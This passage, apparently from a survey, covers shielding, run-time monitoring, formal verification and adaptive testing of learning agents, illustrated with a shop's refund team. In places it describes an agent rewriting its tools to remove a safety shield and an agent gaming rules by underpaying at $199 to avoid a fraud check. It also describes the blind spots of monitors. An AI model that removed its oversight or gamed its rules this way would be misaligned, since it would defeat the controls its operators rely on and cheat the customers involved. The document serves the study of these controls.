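An algorithm then treats the rules and the model as a game between the agent and its environment. It starts with all the states in which no rule has been broken and repeatedly removes any state from which the environment could force the agent out of the remaining set. The states left at the end are the winning ones. In the definition that *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) gives, a state is safe if some strategy keeps the run in safe states whatever the environment does. If $g$ is the current state of the game, $\ell$ the latest observation and $\delta(g,\ell,a)$ the state that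 action $a$ leads to, the shield allows the actions

$$\{a : \delta(g,\ell,a) \in \text{Win}\},$$

where $\text{Win}$ is the set of winning states.

Solving the game in advance lets the shield act before anything goes wrong. In the water tank, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres the level is still safe, but once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres could flow in while none flowed out, filling the tank.

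At run time, the shield can act before the agent chooses an action, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing the chosen action if it is unsafe. In the second case, the agent needs no information about the shield.

### A shield for the refund team

The refund team's shield has to enforce two rules, "never refund the same order twice" and "no refund above $200 without a fraud check". The environment here is mainly the payment provider, which sometimes fails to confirm a payment. A cautious model assumes that an unconfirmed payment may or may not have gone through. Solving the game gives these permissions:

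| Refund record for the order | Refund of $200 or less | Refund above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| No refund sent | Allowed | Allowed after fraud approval |
| Refund sent but not confirmed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Provider confirms failure | Allowed | Allowed after fraud approval |
| Provider confirms payment | Blocked | Blocked |

The unconfirmed refund is like the tank at 94 litres. The shop may not have paid anything yet, but if the agent sends a second refund and the first has already gone through, the customer receives both. The shield therefore allows the agent only harmless actions, such as checking the payment's status, asking the customer to wait or passing the case to a person. Every state needs at least one harmless action, or the agent would get stuck.

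The simplest place for the shield is the payment software, since every refund passes through it. The shield has to be somewhere the agents cannot edit, because a self-evolving agent that rewrites its own tools might otherwise remove it. Like the test oracle, it also needs an up-to-date record of roles to determine whose approval counts.

A shield that replaces actions affects what the agent learns. Suppose the agent tries to send a second refund, the shield substitutes a status check, and the customer leaves satisfied. If the agent's memory records that the refund solved the problem, the agent will propose more refunds in similar cases. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising the agent for the blocked action or crediting it with the result of the replacement action. Either way, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after learning ends.

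In their experiments, learning agents controlled a robot on a grid, a simulated car, a submarine in an Atari game and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when the simulation ended. Across the experiments, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. This is good evidence that a shield need not hold back learning. The experiments are weaker evidence of how hard the model is to write, since they used small simulated worlds whose rules the researchers knew.

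### Shields for agents that act separately

Agents without a shared gateway each need their own shield, and separate shields may keep the team safe but stop it from doing its job. For example, the shop might have two customer-service agents, one for chat and one for email, that send refunds through different providers. If a customer asks both for the same refund, either agent is allowed to pay it, but not both. A shield with no information about the other agent has to block any refund the other might also pay, so both shields block this one and the customer gets nothing.

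Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with contracts. Each agent makes a promise that its own shield enforces. The email agent could promise never to refund an order that has an open chat, which would let the chat agent's shield allow the refund. The reasoning could be circular when each promise relies on the others, so the researchers solve one game for the whole set. They certify a contract only if the promises together imply the team's safety property and the shields can enforce all of them from the start.

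Adalat and colleagues prepare a library of certified contracts before learning begins. During training, the team tries different contracts and favours those that bring more reward, switching only between runs of the task. They tested this on six simulated benchmarks. In one, a runner passes through doors that two teammates hold open by standing on plates. Unless a contract commits the teammates to staying there, the runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors. For three of the six benchmarks, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen safety property. Where independent shields were possible, contracts earned the team more reward, close to that of a team under central control.

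This method suits an organisation that moves between a few known arrangements. The shop could certify one contract for normal weeks and another for the holiday season, then switch between them without a new proof. An unforeseen arrangement or an unplanned number of agents would need a new certificate. The method also requires a finite model of the environment that is exact in every respect relevant to the contracts, which is much easier to provide for a benchmark than for a shop.

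### Monitors and proofs about neural networks

Run-time verification requires less work from the designer. A monitor checks the events in a running system against a formal property and raises an alarm if the property fails. It doesn't plan ahead, so it needs no model of the environment, but the alarm may come after the damage is done. For refunds, a late alarm is sometimes good enough. A monitor could report any claim that has gone unanswered for two days so that an employee could deal with it.

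Farrell and colleagues report on monitors for a spacecraft that removes debris from orbit. The craft uses a camera to find a good place to grip a piece of debris, then grips it with a robotic arm and pulls it closer without a collision. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for an existing version of this system, including some on the choice of grip, the avoidance of collisions and the force applied. They verified the design with a proof tool and ran monitors in simulation and on physical hardware. When they deliberately introduced faults, the monitors could detect them. The experiments also revealed requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation but ran into the limits of the real equipment, which a proof about the simulated system would not have exposed.

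The same report describes an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes and cables. Researchers verified parts of the complete control loop and the neural networks that interpret the sonar images. They added run-time monitoring and a method that recalculates during the mission which states the vehicle could reach, given the uncertainty about its surroundings. The combination makes sense because currents and visibility can change from hour to hour, while the networks stay the same. If the networks kept learning at sea, they would need a new proof after every update, just as the aircraft collision-avoidance network would.

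### When the model is wrong

Every proof in this approach is about a model, so it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the shop's engineers assume that an unconfirmed payment has always failed. The shield then lets the agent try again, and the shop sometimes pays twice, even though the algorithm solved the game correctly.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable. Whether an action is safe depends on the state of the world, so something has to describe that relationship. The model need not be detailed, and it can err on the side of caution, as the assumption about unconfirmed payments does. A model can also help to reveal its own mistakes. If the shield observes an event that the model rules out, such as a payment arriving after a confirmed failure, the shop knows that the guarantee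 no longer holds and can suspend refunds until an engineer has investigated.

Some shields are less demanding. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) mentions probabilistic shields, which limit the chance of a violation, and learned shields, which researchers train when a model or specification is missing or requires too many resources. A learned shield may be practical, but it loses much of the approach's appeal because the shop then has a second learned component to validate.

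Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, shows how easily a proof can hide a wrong assumption. His example is a robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. He measures the remaining work as

$$M = \frac{h}{2} + \sum_{\ell} w(\ell),$$

where $h$ is the rubbish the robot is holding and $w(\ell)$ is the rubbish it believes is at location $\ell$, with a high value for places it has not yet examined. Picking up, dropping and examining all reduce $M$, and the robot never makes two moves in a row. So $M$ must reach zero, and the robot must finish with a clean grid.

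The proof looks sound, but it assumes that there is at least one bin and that the robot's beliefs about the rubbish are true. If the robot believes a dirty square is clean, it stops early, and if it believes a clean square is dirty, it tries forever to pick up rubbish that isn't there. Similarly, the refund agent could pay twice, despite a proof that it never does, if its record of past payments is wrong.

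Winikoff found these faults by running the robot from each of the nearly 36 million possible starting positions on a grid of four squares, which took 44 minutes. A hundred random tests revealed two kinds of fault, and a thousand revealed all four that can occur when there are bins. After he added the missing assumptions, the exhaustive run of his abstract model produced no errors. The proof extended this result to grids of any size, which no amount of testing could do.

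He concludes that formal verification is necessary but too narrow on its own. He argues for proofs partly because they combine. If one proof shows that every fraud check ends in a recorded decision, and another shows that refunds are correct given such a decision, together they cover the whole process. Passed tests don't combine like this, because the refund tests may not have included the decisions that the fraud check produces.

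To deal with hidden assumptions, Winikoff cites a proposal by the computer scientist John Rushby to verify an adaptive system before deployment and then check at run time that the proof's assumptions still hold. The shop could, for instance, compare the agent's payment records with the provider's every hour. This works only for assumptions that somebody has written down, so Winikoff wants tests to help find the hidden ones.

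Winikoff also argues that most failures have causes outside the code. He cites Donald MacKenzie, who analysed about 1,100 computer-related deaths up to 1992 and attributed more than 90% to the interaction between people and computers and no more than 3% to software errors. The figures are old, and software errors may matter more when agents make decisions that people used to make. Verification can also take people into account. In work that Winikoff describes, researchers modelled an aircraft's controls and a pilot's beliefs about them, then used model checking to find situations in which those beliefs were wrong.

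### Needs that are hard to write as properties

Even simple goals resist precise statement. Winikoff points out that "the agent eventually succeeds" is too weak, since it sets no time limit, and also too strong, since success is sometimes impossible. A shop that promised to pay every valid claim eventually could keep its word by paying in ten years, and would break it if a customer had closed the only account it could pay into. He tries requiring success only where success is possible:

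$$(I \wedge \exists A\,[A]G) \Rightarrow [P]G.$$

In words, if some sequence of actions $A$ would achieve the goal $G$ from the starting conditions $I$, then the agent's program $P$ must achieve $G$. This requirement is still too strong. If a prize lies behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one, a winning action exists, but the agent cannot know which it is. Similarly, when a customer and a courier disagree about whether a parcel arrived, one decision is right, but the agent may lack the evidence to make it. Winikoff thinks a better formula is possible, but expects it to be more complicated and harder to verify.

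Fairness is harder still, because the shop can require the agent to treat identical claims alike, but real claims are rarely identical, and deciding which differences matter is most of the problem. Supporters of this approach can accept that, because they promise to guarantee only the critical properties. Many of the worst failures, such as double payments, are easy to state precisely, and for these a shield gives stronger assurance than any number of test runs without a failure.

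The shop still has to find out whether it has chosen the right properties. An agent that learned to reject every claim would obey both of the refund team's firm rules. So would one that learned to offer $199 to customers owed $300, because the smaller amount needs no fraud check. The engineers can write a new rule against each of these habits, but only after somebody notices it.

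## The case for continuous testing with tests that adapt

An agent that learns can pick up a bad habit at any time, so some researchers want to keep testing agents throughout their use, with tests that change as the agents do. The main purpose is to find failures that nobody thought to rule out in advance.

Nguyen (2008) argues in *Testing Techniques for Software Agents* that a single run of a test suite may miss faults that a later run would reveal, because an agent's behaviour can change when it learns or when other agents it depends on change. *Evolutionary testing of autonomous software agents* adds changing goals as another cause. If this is right, it is worth repeating old tests.

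A system can adapt to a fixed test, which is a separate reason to change the tests themselves. Kidney and Denzinger's *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* describes this problem in a university course where students program teams of simulated rescue robots. If the instructors always test a team alongside the same other teams, students can tune their robots to those teams instead of finding generally good ways to cooperate. A refund agent that receives feedback on the same fifty test claims every week could similarly adapt to those claims, without anyone intending it.

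### Breeding tests towards failure

Nguyen's method starts from soft goals, which are wishes with no clear line between success and failure, such as "be robust". The thesis compares testing to recruitment. The agent is a candidate on trial, and the stakeholders' soft goals are the criteria for the job. In the main example, the manager of an airport building wants a cleaning agent that is robust and efficient. Turning such wishes into tests takes four steps:

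1. Choose measures for each soft goal. For robustness, Nguyen uses the battery level and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. Set a threshold for each measure. The cleaner fails if its battery drops below 10%, for instance, or if it comes closer to an obstacle than a chosen distance.
3. Turn a measure into a fitness function, a score that tells a search which tests to develop further. If $d_e(t)$ is the cleaner's distance from the nearest obstacle at time $t$ in environment $e$, the score is $\min_t d_e(t)$, and the search tries to make it as small as possible.
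4. Breed test environments that score better and better.

The search breeds a population of environments, such as floor plans that divide a room into a grid of cells. The cleaner works in each one while monitors record what it does. The search then combines parts of the two environments with the best scores to make two new ones, and sometimes alters a detail at random. The new environments join the population, and the cycle repeats until the scores have stopped improving for a set number of rounds.

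Suppose the customer-service agent has picked up the habit of offering $199 to anyone owed more than $200. To test fairness, the refund team could measure the shortfall, which is the share of the money owed that a customer does not receive. The shop tolerates a shortfall of up to 10%. The tester invents the claims, so it can calculate the shortfall for each one. The first random batch happens to include a claim for $210, where the shortfall is 5%. That claim passes, but it scores higher than the small claims, which the agent pays in full, so the search keeps it and varies it. Variants for $300 and $400 have shortfalls of 34% and 50%, which exceed the limit and expose the habit.

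A pass or fail result could not have guided the search, because the claim for $210 and a claim for $20 both pass. The method therefore needs a measure that worsens gradually as the agent approaches failure. Nguyen concedes that converting soft goals into measures is tricky and depends on the problem. A badly chosen measure can also mislead the search. If the shop measured fairness by how politely the agent replies, the search would produce tests that are harder to answer politely, and the $199 habit would remain.

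Nguyen tested the cleaner with random environments as well as bred ones. In the thesis's three experiments, random tests were effective at causing crashes, while tests that drew on the agents' shared vocabulary were strong at finding communication faults. Researchers have since applied search to newer kinds of agent. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses it to look for faults that could lead to critical failures in agents that learned by trial and error.

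Soft goals also help with the oracle, since an agent that adapts may reach a good result in several ways. Eberhardinger's *Model-based, Adaptive Testing of Organic Computing Systems* proposes judging such a system by a "corridor of correct behaviour", a set of constraints the whole system should satisfy. In its example, software agents control power plants that share out the demand for electricity. If one plant produces too little and the others make up the difference, the system is still in the corridor and the test should pass. The system can also leave the corridor without failing, as long as it can reorganise itself to return and behaves safely in the meantime. The paper is an early outline of doctoral work and does not evaluate the idea.

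### Testers that learn to make a group fail

The tests can also be agents. In *Using learning of behavior to test multi-agent systems*, Denzinger divides the agents in a test into three groups. The tested agents are the system under test. The attack agents play its users or the other systems it deals with. Bystanders also interact with the system, but the tester cannot replace them or prefers not to. A learning program gives each attack agent a sequence of actions, observes what happens, resets the tested agents and tries again with sequences improved by the same kind of breeding. The attack agents need not communicate because the program coordinates them.

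Kidney and Denzinger used this approach on a student team in the rescue simulator, where robots dig survivors out of the rubble after an earthquake. Some pieces of rubble need several robots working together. The researchers evolved one group of testers to help the student team as much as possible and another to keep its score low.

The hostile testers tried to minimise a simple total. After each round, the learning program counted the survivors for whom the student team had earned points, and it added these counts over the whole run, so delaying a rescue helped the testers even if they couldn't prevent it. The program also looked for the moment when a promising attack started to go wrong, and concentrated its changes on the actions just before that moment.

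The hostile testers exposed breakdowns in the students' cooperation and some plainly confused behaviour. The instructors often don't know what good teamwork looks like under a given semester's rules, but they could find these problems just by counting survivors. The helpful testers showed how much the team could achieve with good partners.

Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2009), in *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, went further and attacked the adaptation itself. They tested a group of agents that collect and deliver goods as orders arrive. The first version had no adviser, and the tester searched for sequences of orders with a high value of

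$$\frac{\text{cost of the agents' solution} - \text{cost of the best solution}}{\text{cost of the best solution}}.$$

The tester found sequences on which the agents did about 3.5 times worse than a very good solution.

The second version had an adviser that learned. The adviser collected the agents' histories, looked for recurring orders they had handled badly, worked out a better way to handle them and sent the agents new rules. The tester evolved two sequences together. The adviser learned a pattern from the first, and the second made the resulting rules harmful. Hudson and colleagues ran the second sequence with and without the adviser's rules to measure how much of the damage came from learning. At worst, the rules roughly doubled the cost.

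A fraudster might attack the refund team in a similar way. The agent could learn to trust photographs of broken vases from fifty honest claims, and the fraudster could then exploit that trust with ten dishonest ones. To test for this, the shop would send the ten dishonest claims to two copies of the agent, one with the memory of the fifty and one without. If the first copy paid nine and the second paid three, the shop would know that the memory caused the difference, which it could not have learned from either copy's results alone.

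### Testers that behave like people

Many failures happen only if a person does several things in a particular order, and random tests rarely complete the sequence. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, used BDI agents to generate tests with such sequences. The agents represented the people, the sensors and a simplified robot, though the robots being tested were not BDI agents. An extra agent controlled the scenario by sending the others beliefs, such as "the person is bored", and different beliefs led them to carry out different plans. The researchers recorded the agents' actions, removed the robot's part and used the rest to test the real control code in a simulator.

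In the first scenario, a robot helps a person assemble a table by handing over its legs one at a time. The robot should let go of a leg only if sensors show that the person is looking at it, has a hand near it and is holding it. In the second, a robot fetches food and does other chores in a flat where a small dog gets in its way. Each control program had about 265 lines of code.

The researchers compared three ways of generating tests, using each to produce 160 tests for the table and 50 for the flat. Pseudorandom generation chose sequences of actions at random. For model checking, the researchers specified properties such as "the robot reaches the table within a minute". The checker returned a run of its model that satisfied the property, and the person's part of that run became a test. The third method used the BDI agents.

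Together, the BDI tests executed 92% of the code in the table scenario and 86% in the flat scenario, more than either of the other methods. In the flat scenario, the pseudorandom tests covered the most code at first but soon stopped reaching new code. In the table scenario, the researchers wanted to see 14 groups of human and robot behaviour. The other two methods covered all 14, but the pseudorandom tests missed 3, including every case in which the person asked for four legs and was ready to take at least one.

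The results on violations are more mixed than the results on coverage. This is how many of the 160 table tests broke each requirement:

| Requirement | Pseudorandom | Model checking | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide within the time limit | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep hold of the leg if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

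No test broke the other two requirements. Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the BDI tests were the most effective at finding violations, because only they broke the third requirement. That is fair if the aim is to find as many kinds of failure as possible, but it rests on two tests out of 160, and the other methods produced more examples of every other failure. In the flat, all three methods broke all four requirements, often because the robot hit the dog, fell over and couldn't get up.

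The BDI models took less time to build than the model checker's models, about 6 hours compared with 10.5 for the table and 3 compared with 5.5 for the flat. They also produced tests at a steady rate, whereas the model checker took between a thousandth of a second and 33 seconds for each table test. The researchers computed every test before the simulation began. They write that this is suitable when the system and its environment do not change, but that robots that learn will need tests generated during the run.

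Testers that react during the run have since appeared in simulations of self-driving cars, including in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues). *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compares several kinds of simulated pedestrian on a straight road 99 metres long. Some act at random, some start to cross when the car comes near, and some learn by trial and error. A test counts as interesting if a pedestrian enters the car's path while the car can still avoid a collision. Each kind of pedestrian appeared in groups of one to five, with five runs of 100 tests for each group size, or 2,500 tests per kind.

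Franco-Vivo reports that pedestrians that respond to the car produced twice as many effective tests as a pseudorandom approach. In small groups, however, the pedestrians that made more deliberate decisions covered fewer different situations, because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting. The study did not record whether the car passed the tests, so it is evidence of how well the pedestrians test the car, not of how safe the car is.

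Simulated customers, like those in *τ-bench*, can do the same for the refund team. Unlike a script, which sends the same second message whatever the agent replies, a simulated customer can respond to a request for a photograph by sending a misleading one. The shop could give each customer a goal, such as getting money they aren't owed, and use a search to vary the goals, the orders and the customers' patience. The shop would also need to check the simulated customers, since one that forgets what it ordered may make a sound agent look confused.

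### Tests that stay with the system

Nguyen built a tool called eCAT that keeps testing without supervision. A person only starts the process and checks the findings at the end. A tester agent sends messages to the agents under test, while a monitoring agent on each platform watches for crashes and broken constraints and reports to a central monitor. The results guide the next round of tests. In one experiment, Nguyen ran the tool on agents that find and exchange bibliographic records, and tracked how many real and planted bugs each cycle revealed. Nguyen warns that the monitors might affect the agents' behaviour or speed, so they have to be as unobtrusive as possible.

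*Test Agents* (Enoiu and Frasheri, 2018) proposes making each test case an agent that decides when to run and whether to help other tests. Suppose a code change prevents one test from exercising every branch of a function. It asks two other tests for help. One declines because the request has nothing to do with its purpose, and the other accepts. A test that can no longer serve its purpose retires itself, and a test engineer helps to redesign it. In the refund team, a test of the $200 limit could retire this way when the supervising agent changed who may approve large refunds. The paper sets out a vision, and Enoiu and Frasheri had not yet built or evaluated a test agent.

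The proposal by Abbass and colleagues is closer to what a learning agent needs. Watchdog agents would monitor all the system's inputs and outputs, block unacceptable actions and put test questions to the system while it is in service. The idea was inspired by behavioural tests on animals such as guide dogs, in which researchers provoke a response in a standard situation and compare it with other animals' responses. Several watchdogs would divide the possible behaviours among themselves, and a "shepherd" agent would direct each one to the areas that need more testing.

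Like Enoiu and Frasheri, Abbass and colleagues present a design and no experiments. They acknowledge several difficulties. Finding an input that makes a system behave in a given way can be computationally intractable. A watchdog has to restrict a new agent severely or test it intensively before the agent can work freely. The watchdog may also miss a long series of harmless actions that together do harm, such as many small refunds to one fraudster. The evidence for adaptive tests therefore comes mainly from simulators and small systems, and lifelong adaptive testing is still largely a plan.

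### Failures that may never happen in use

A search can find failures so contrived that no customer would cause them. Hudson and colleagues say of their own result that the sudden changes that harmed the advised agents should be rare in the settings the adviser was designed for. The search also doesn't measure how common a failure is. If 40 of 100 bred tests fail, that doesn't mean the failure rate in service is 40%, because the search selected tests that were likely to fail.

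One remedy is to build realism into the search. Franco-Vivo's most sophisticated pedestrian plans a path that minimises

$$w_1\int_0^T \lVert P(t)-C(t)\rVert\,dt \;+\; w_2 \times \text{time on the road} \;+\; w_3 \times \text{changes of direction},$$

where $P$ and $C$ are the positions of the pedestrian and the car, and the weights $w$ set the balance. The first term draws the pedestrian towards the car, while the other two discourage loitering and zigzagging. A simulated customer could have similar penalties for sending fifty messages or changing the order number each time. The weights require care, though, as a heavy penalty for odd behaviour would also exclude real customers who behave oddly.

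Once the search finds a failure, the shop can use its records to estimate how often it would occur. Suppose the team loses track of a claim if the payment provider is slow to confirm, the customer writes by both chat and email, and the refund exceeds $200. If these conditions occur in 2%, 1% and 10% of cases and are independent, all three coincide once in 50,000 refunds. At 500 refunds a day, that is once every 100 days. But they may not be independent, because customers who are waiting for money are more likely to use both channels. If 20% of them do, the failure occurs every five days.

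How often a failure occurs in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it will occur under deliberate abuse. A failure that honest customers would trigger once a century could happen daily after a fraudster discovers it. Denzinger points out that some users look for unexpected behaviour to exploit, and argues that a tester should try to stay one step ahead of them.

### Checking the tester

A tester that learns also has to be validated, but some of its mistakes are more serious than others. If it reports a false failure, an engineer can replay the case and dismiss it, though this takes some time. A search that finds no failures is more worrying, because the agent may be sound or the tester may be too weak to find its failures.

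Planted faults help to tell these apart. Nguyen makes many copies of an agent's program and puts one known fault in each, such as a changed condition. A test detects the fault if the altered copy behaves differently from the original. A test that exposes 14 of 20 planted faults scores 0.7, and the search can evolve tests that score higher. The shop could plant faults in its own team by removing the fraud-check tool from one copy and adding a false precedent to the memory of another. If a tester misses both, the shop has little reason to trust it when it reports that all is well. The method assumes that tests which catch planted faults also catch real ones. This is less certain for habits an agent has learned than for programming mistakes.

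Abbass and colleagues want the part of a watchdog that judges actions to consist of readable "if-then" rules. Learning could update the rules, but only slowly and conservatively. That makes the judge easier to check than the agent, although the slow updates mean the judge will lag behind when the shop's policy changes quickly.

### When a test teaches the agent

Testing a live agent can change it. If the refund agent stores every case, fraudulent test claims may lead it to treat honest customers with suspicion later. During a test, Abbass and colleagues would send the agent's answers to the watchdog instead of carrying them out. This protects the customers and the shop's money but does not by itself stop the agent from remembering the test claims.

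Denzinger's reset after each cycle deals with memory more directly. The shop can copy an agent in service every night, test the copy and then discard it. The copy may learn during the test, because nothing it learns returns to the live agent, and it has to learn if the tester is looking for attacks that exploit learning. The shop has to repeat this whenever the agent changes in ways that matter. Copying is harder when the agent works with others, because the shop can copy its own three agents but not the payment provider's systems or the couriers. It has to simulate those, and any mistake in the simulation carries over into the tests.

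## How much of an agent's behaviour tests can cover

A search for failures can show that an agent has faults, but not how much of its behaviour remains untested. Supporters of proof argue that any practical set of tests covers only a tiny fraction of that behaviour. Supporters of testing can reply that people rely on ordinary software, which *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes is also impossible to test exhaustively. Researchers have calculated how many tests BDI agents would need, and the number depends heavily on the coverage criterion.

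### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree shows everything a BDI agent might do to achieve a goal. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into its steps, which are either actions or smaller goals with plans of their own. The agent achieves a goal if any one of the goal's plans succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if every step does.

Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of an agent whose goal is to get home by train, bicycle or bus. If it walks to the station and finds that the trains are delayed, the train plan fails and the agent picks another plan that suits the situation. Many BDI platforms recover from failure in this way, trying each plan at most once.

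Suppose the refund agent has the goal of returning a customer's money and two plans with one action each. Plan A refunds the customer's card, and plan B sends a bank transfer. Without recovery, the agent picks one plan, which either succeeds or fails, so there are four possible runs. With recovery there are six:

1. A succeeds.
2. A fails, then B succeeds.
3. A fails, then B fails.
4. B succeeds.
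5. B fails, then A succeeds.
6. B fails, then A fails.

Recovery adds only two runs here, but its effect compounds in larger trees. Say each of two plans can succeed in $s$ ways and fail in $f$ ways. Without recovery, the goal has $2s$ successful runs and $2f$ failing ones. With recovery it has

$$2s + 2fs \quad\text{successful runs and}\quad 2f^2 \quad\text{failing runs},$$

because the agent can follow any failed attempt at one plan with any attempt at the other.

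Now make the small goal part of a longer plan that consists of an action, the goal, another action, a second goal of the same shape and a final action. Each goal can succeed in 4 ways and fail in 2, so the plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at any of its five steps, in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 ways. A goal with two such plans therefore has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful runs and 2 × 31² = 1,922 failing ones. Adding one more layer in the same way gives a tree with 62 actions:

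| Layers of goals | Actions in the tree | Runs without recovery | Runs with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 34 | 2,946 |
| 3 | 62 | 742 | About 25 trillion |

Of the 25 trillion runs, 6.33 trillion succeed and 18.2 trillion fail. At a thousand tests a second, trying each run once would take nearly 800 years.

### Reasons to doubt the large numbers

In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield used these counts to measure how hard BDI agents are to test. They applied path coverage, which requires the tests to exercise every path through the program. They admit that their trees are unrealistically regular, since every goal has the same number of plans, all of them usable, and every plan above the bottom layer has the same number of smaller goals. The model also leaves out some complications that would add paths, such as goals that the agent pursues in parallel.

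Many of the paths involve an implausible number of failed actions, but even without those there are too many to test. For a tree with 363 actions, Winikoff and Cranefield counted only the paths in which at most a tenth of the actions fail, and found about $10^{48}$.

An agent can have many failing paths and still rarely fail. If each action in that tree has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the agent misses its main goal 72% of the time without recovery but only 0.81% of the time with it. Recovery therefore makes the agent more reliable but its failures harder to trigger with ordinary tests, which is a good reason to search for them deliberately.

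The tester also has to judge whether each run is correct, because an agent can achieve its goal and still behave incorrectly. Winikoff and Cranefield mention a traffic agent that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. Similarly, the refund agent could achieve its goal of returning the money by paying the customer twice.

Ordinary programs can have many paths as well. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that a program with 62 statements and no loops can have up to about 7 billion. Few programs come close to the maximum for their size. Among all possible programs with seven statements, the maximum is 12 paths and the average is 4.4. The agent is clearly harder to test by this measure, but 7 billion tests are already too many. If software had to pass a test of every path to be trusted, much ordinary software would fail too.

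To check their model, Winikoff and Cranefield programmed two small trees in JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and made it follow every possible choice. The runs were exactly those they had predicted, 6 for one tree and 162 for the other. They also checked it against the published diagram of an agent system for managing business processes at the carmaker Daimler. That system's tree has 57 goals and, with recovery, between 1.6 trillion and $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ paths, depending on how many actions each plan contains. The lower figure is smaller than the total for the regular tree above, which has only 21 goals, so real trees may be easier to test than the model's regular trees, though they are still far too large for path coverage.

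Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. They argue that testing its parts doesn't solve the problem, because it is hard to reproduce every situation in which the agent might pursue a smaller goal. They suggest adding formal proofs and, where mistakes would be serious, building safety precautions around the agent. However, they considered the proof methods of the time unready for industrial systems.

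### Covering every branch instead

*How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) repeated the analysis with branch coverage, which requires tests to cover every branch but not every combination of branches. The tree with 62 actions now needs 78 tests, and a tree with 776 actions needs 808. One run passes through many branches, so the number of tests grows with the size of the tree rather than the number of combinations.

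*BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) reports higher figures for the same trees. These figures match the results of Winikoff's equations if every goal has an extra branch for the case where no plan is usable.

| Actions | Plans per goal | Successful paths | Tests for branch coverage, 2016 | Tests for branch coverage, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2 | $6.33 \times 10^{12}$ | 78 | 141 |
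| 363 | 3 | $1.02 \times 10^{107}$ | 2,961 | 6,391 |
| 776 | 2 | $1.82 \times 10^{157}$ | 808 | 1,585 |
| 627 | 3 | $3.13 \times 10^{184}$ | 4,767 | 10,777 |

An automated test suite can handle even the higher figures, although an agent with random behaviour needs several runs of each test. The number of plans per goal matters more than the size of the tree, so the tree with 627 actions needs more tests than the one with 776.

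The gap between agents and ordinary software also narrows. Without error handling, an ordinary program needs at most one test per statement, or 776 tests for 776 statements. If 1% of its statements handle errors, which is realistic, the maximum rises to 6,940, well above the 1,585 for the agent. In Winikoff's other three cases, the agent still needs more tests than the ordinary program.

The 2017 analysis also found that disabling recovery barely reduces the number of tests needed for branch coverage. A developer who can run enough tests for branch coverage therefore has little reason to disable recovery to make the agent easier to test.

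### What branch coverage can miss

Winikoff stresses that branch coverage is generally considered a minimum, even for ordinary software. It may be too weak for agents because their earlier actions change the situation in which they later act.

Suppose the refund agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions about each claim. Two tests can cover every branch, one with "yes" throughout and one with "no", but there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 paths. Say the third decision is whether to open a dispute with the payment provider, which sometimes pays the customer automatically, and the eighth is whether to check for such a payment before sending a refund. The customer can be paid twice only if the agent opens a dispute and then skips the check, and neither test includes that combination.

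A compromise is to test every combination of outcomes for each pair of decisions. Six well-chosen tests are enough for ten yes-or-no decisions, and in at least one of them the agent would open the dispute and skip the check. The tests could still miss a fault that depends on three decisions.

Even path coverage has gaps, because it ignores the values the program handles. An agent that pays $199 to a customer owed $300 may follow the same path as one that correctly pays a $199 claim. With trillions of possible paths, passing tests cannot rule out every failure, which is a reason to prove the most critical properties.

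### How much existing tests cover

Developers of language-model agents rarely come close to full branch coverage, even though it may be feasible. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the harness, the code around the model that manages its memory, tools and workflow, was covered by the developers' own tests in ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the tests covered 37% of all branches and 41% of the branches that depend on the model's output.

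Xiong and colleagues also examined a random sample of 700 conditions that depend on the model's output. The tests never reached half of them and tried every outcome for only a quarter. Recovery from errors was one of the weak points. The tests fully covered only 9 of the 51 conditions that handle errors, compared with 15 of the 30 that enforce policies. Xiong and colleagues suggest that policy decisions are easier to test because a tester can set them directly, whereas recovery often depends on what the agent has already done.

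Better testing tools can help. The tests for one agent, Kimi Code, covered 83% of the branches that depend on the model's output. Its developers had built reusable helpers that imitate the model's replies and the services the agent uses. Xiong and colleagues also built a test generator, which found 122 faults in the ten agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

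A test can cover a branch without detecting a fault in it. When the researchers planted faults in the code that depends on the model's output, the developers' tests caught only about a third of them. The tests ran the code containing about another quarter of the faults but did not detect them.

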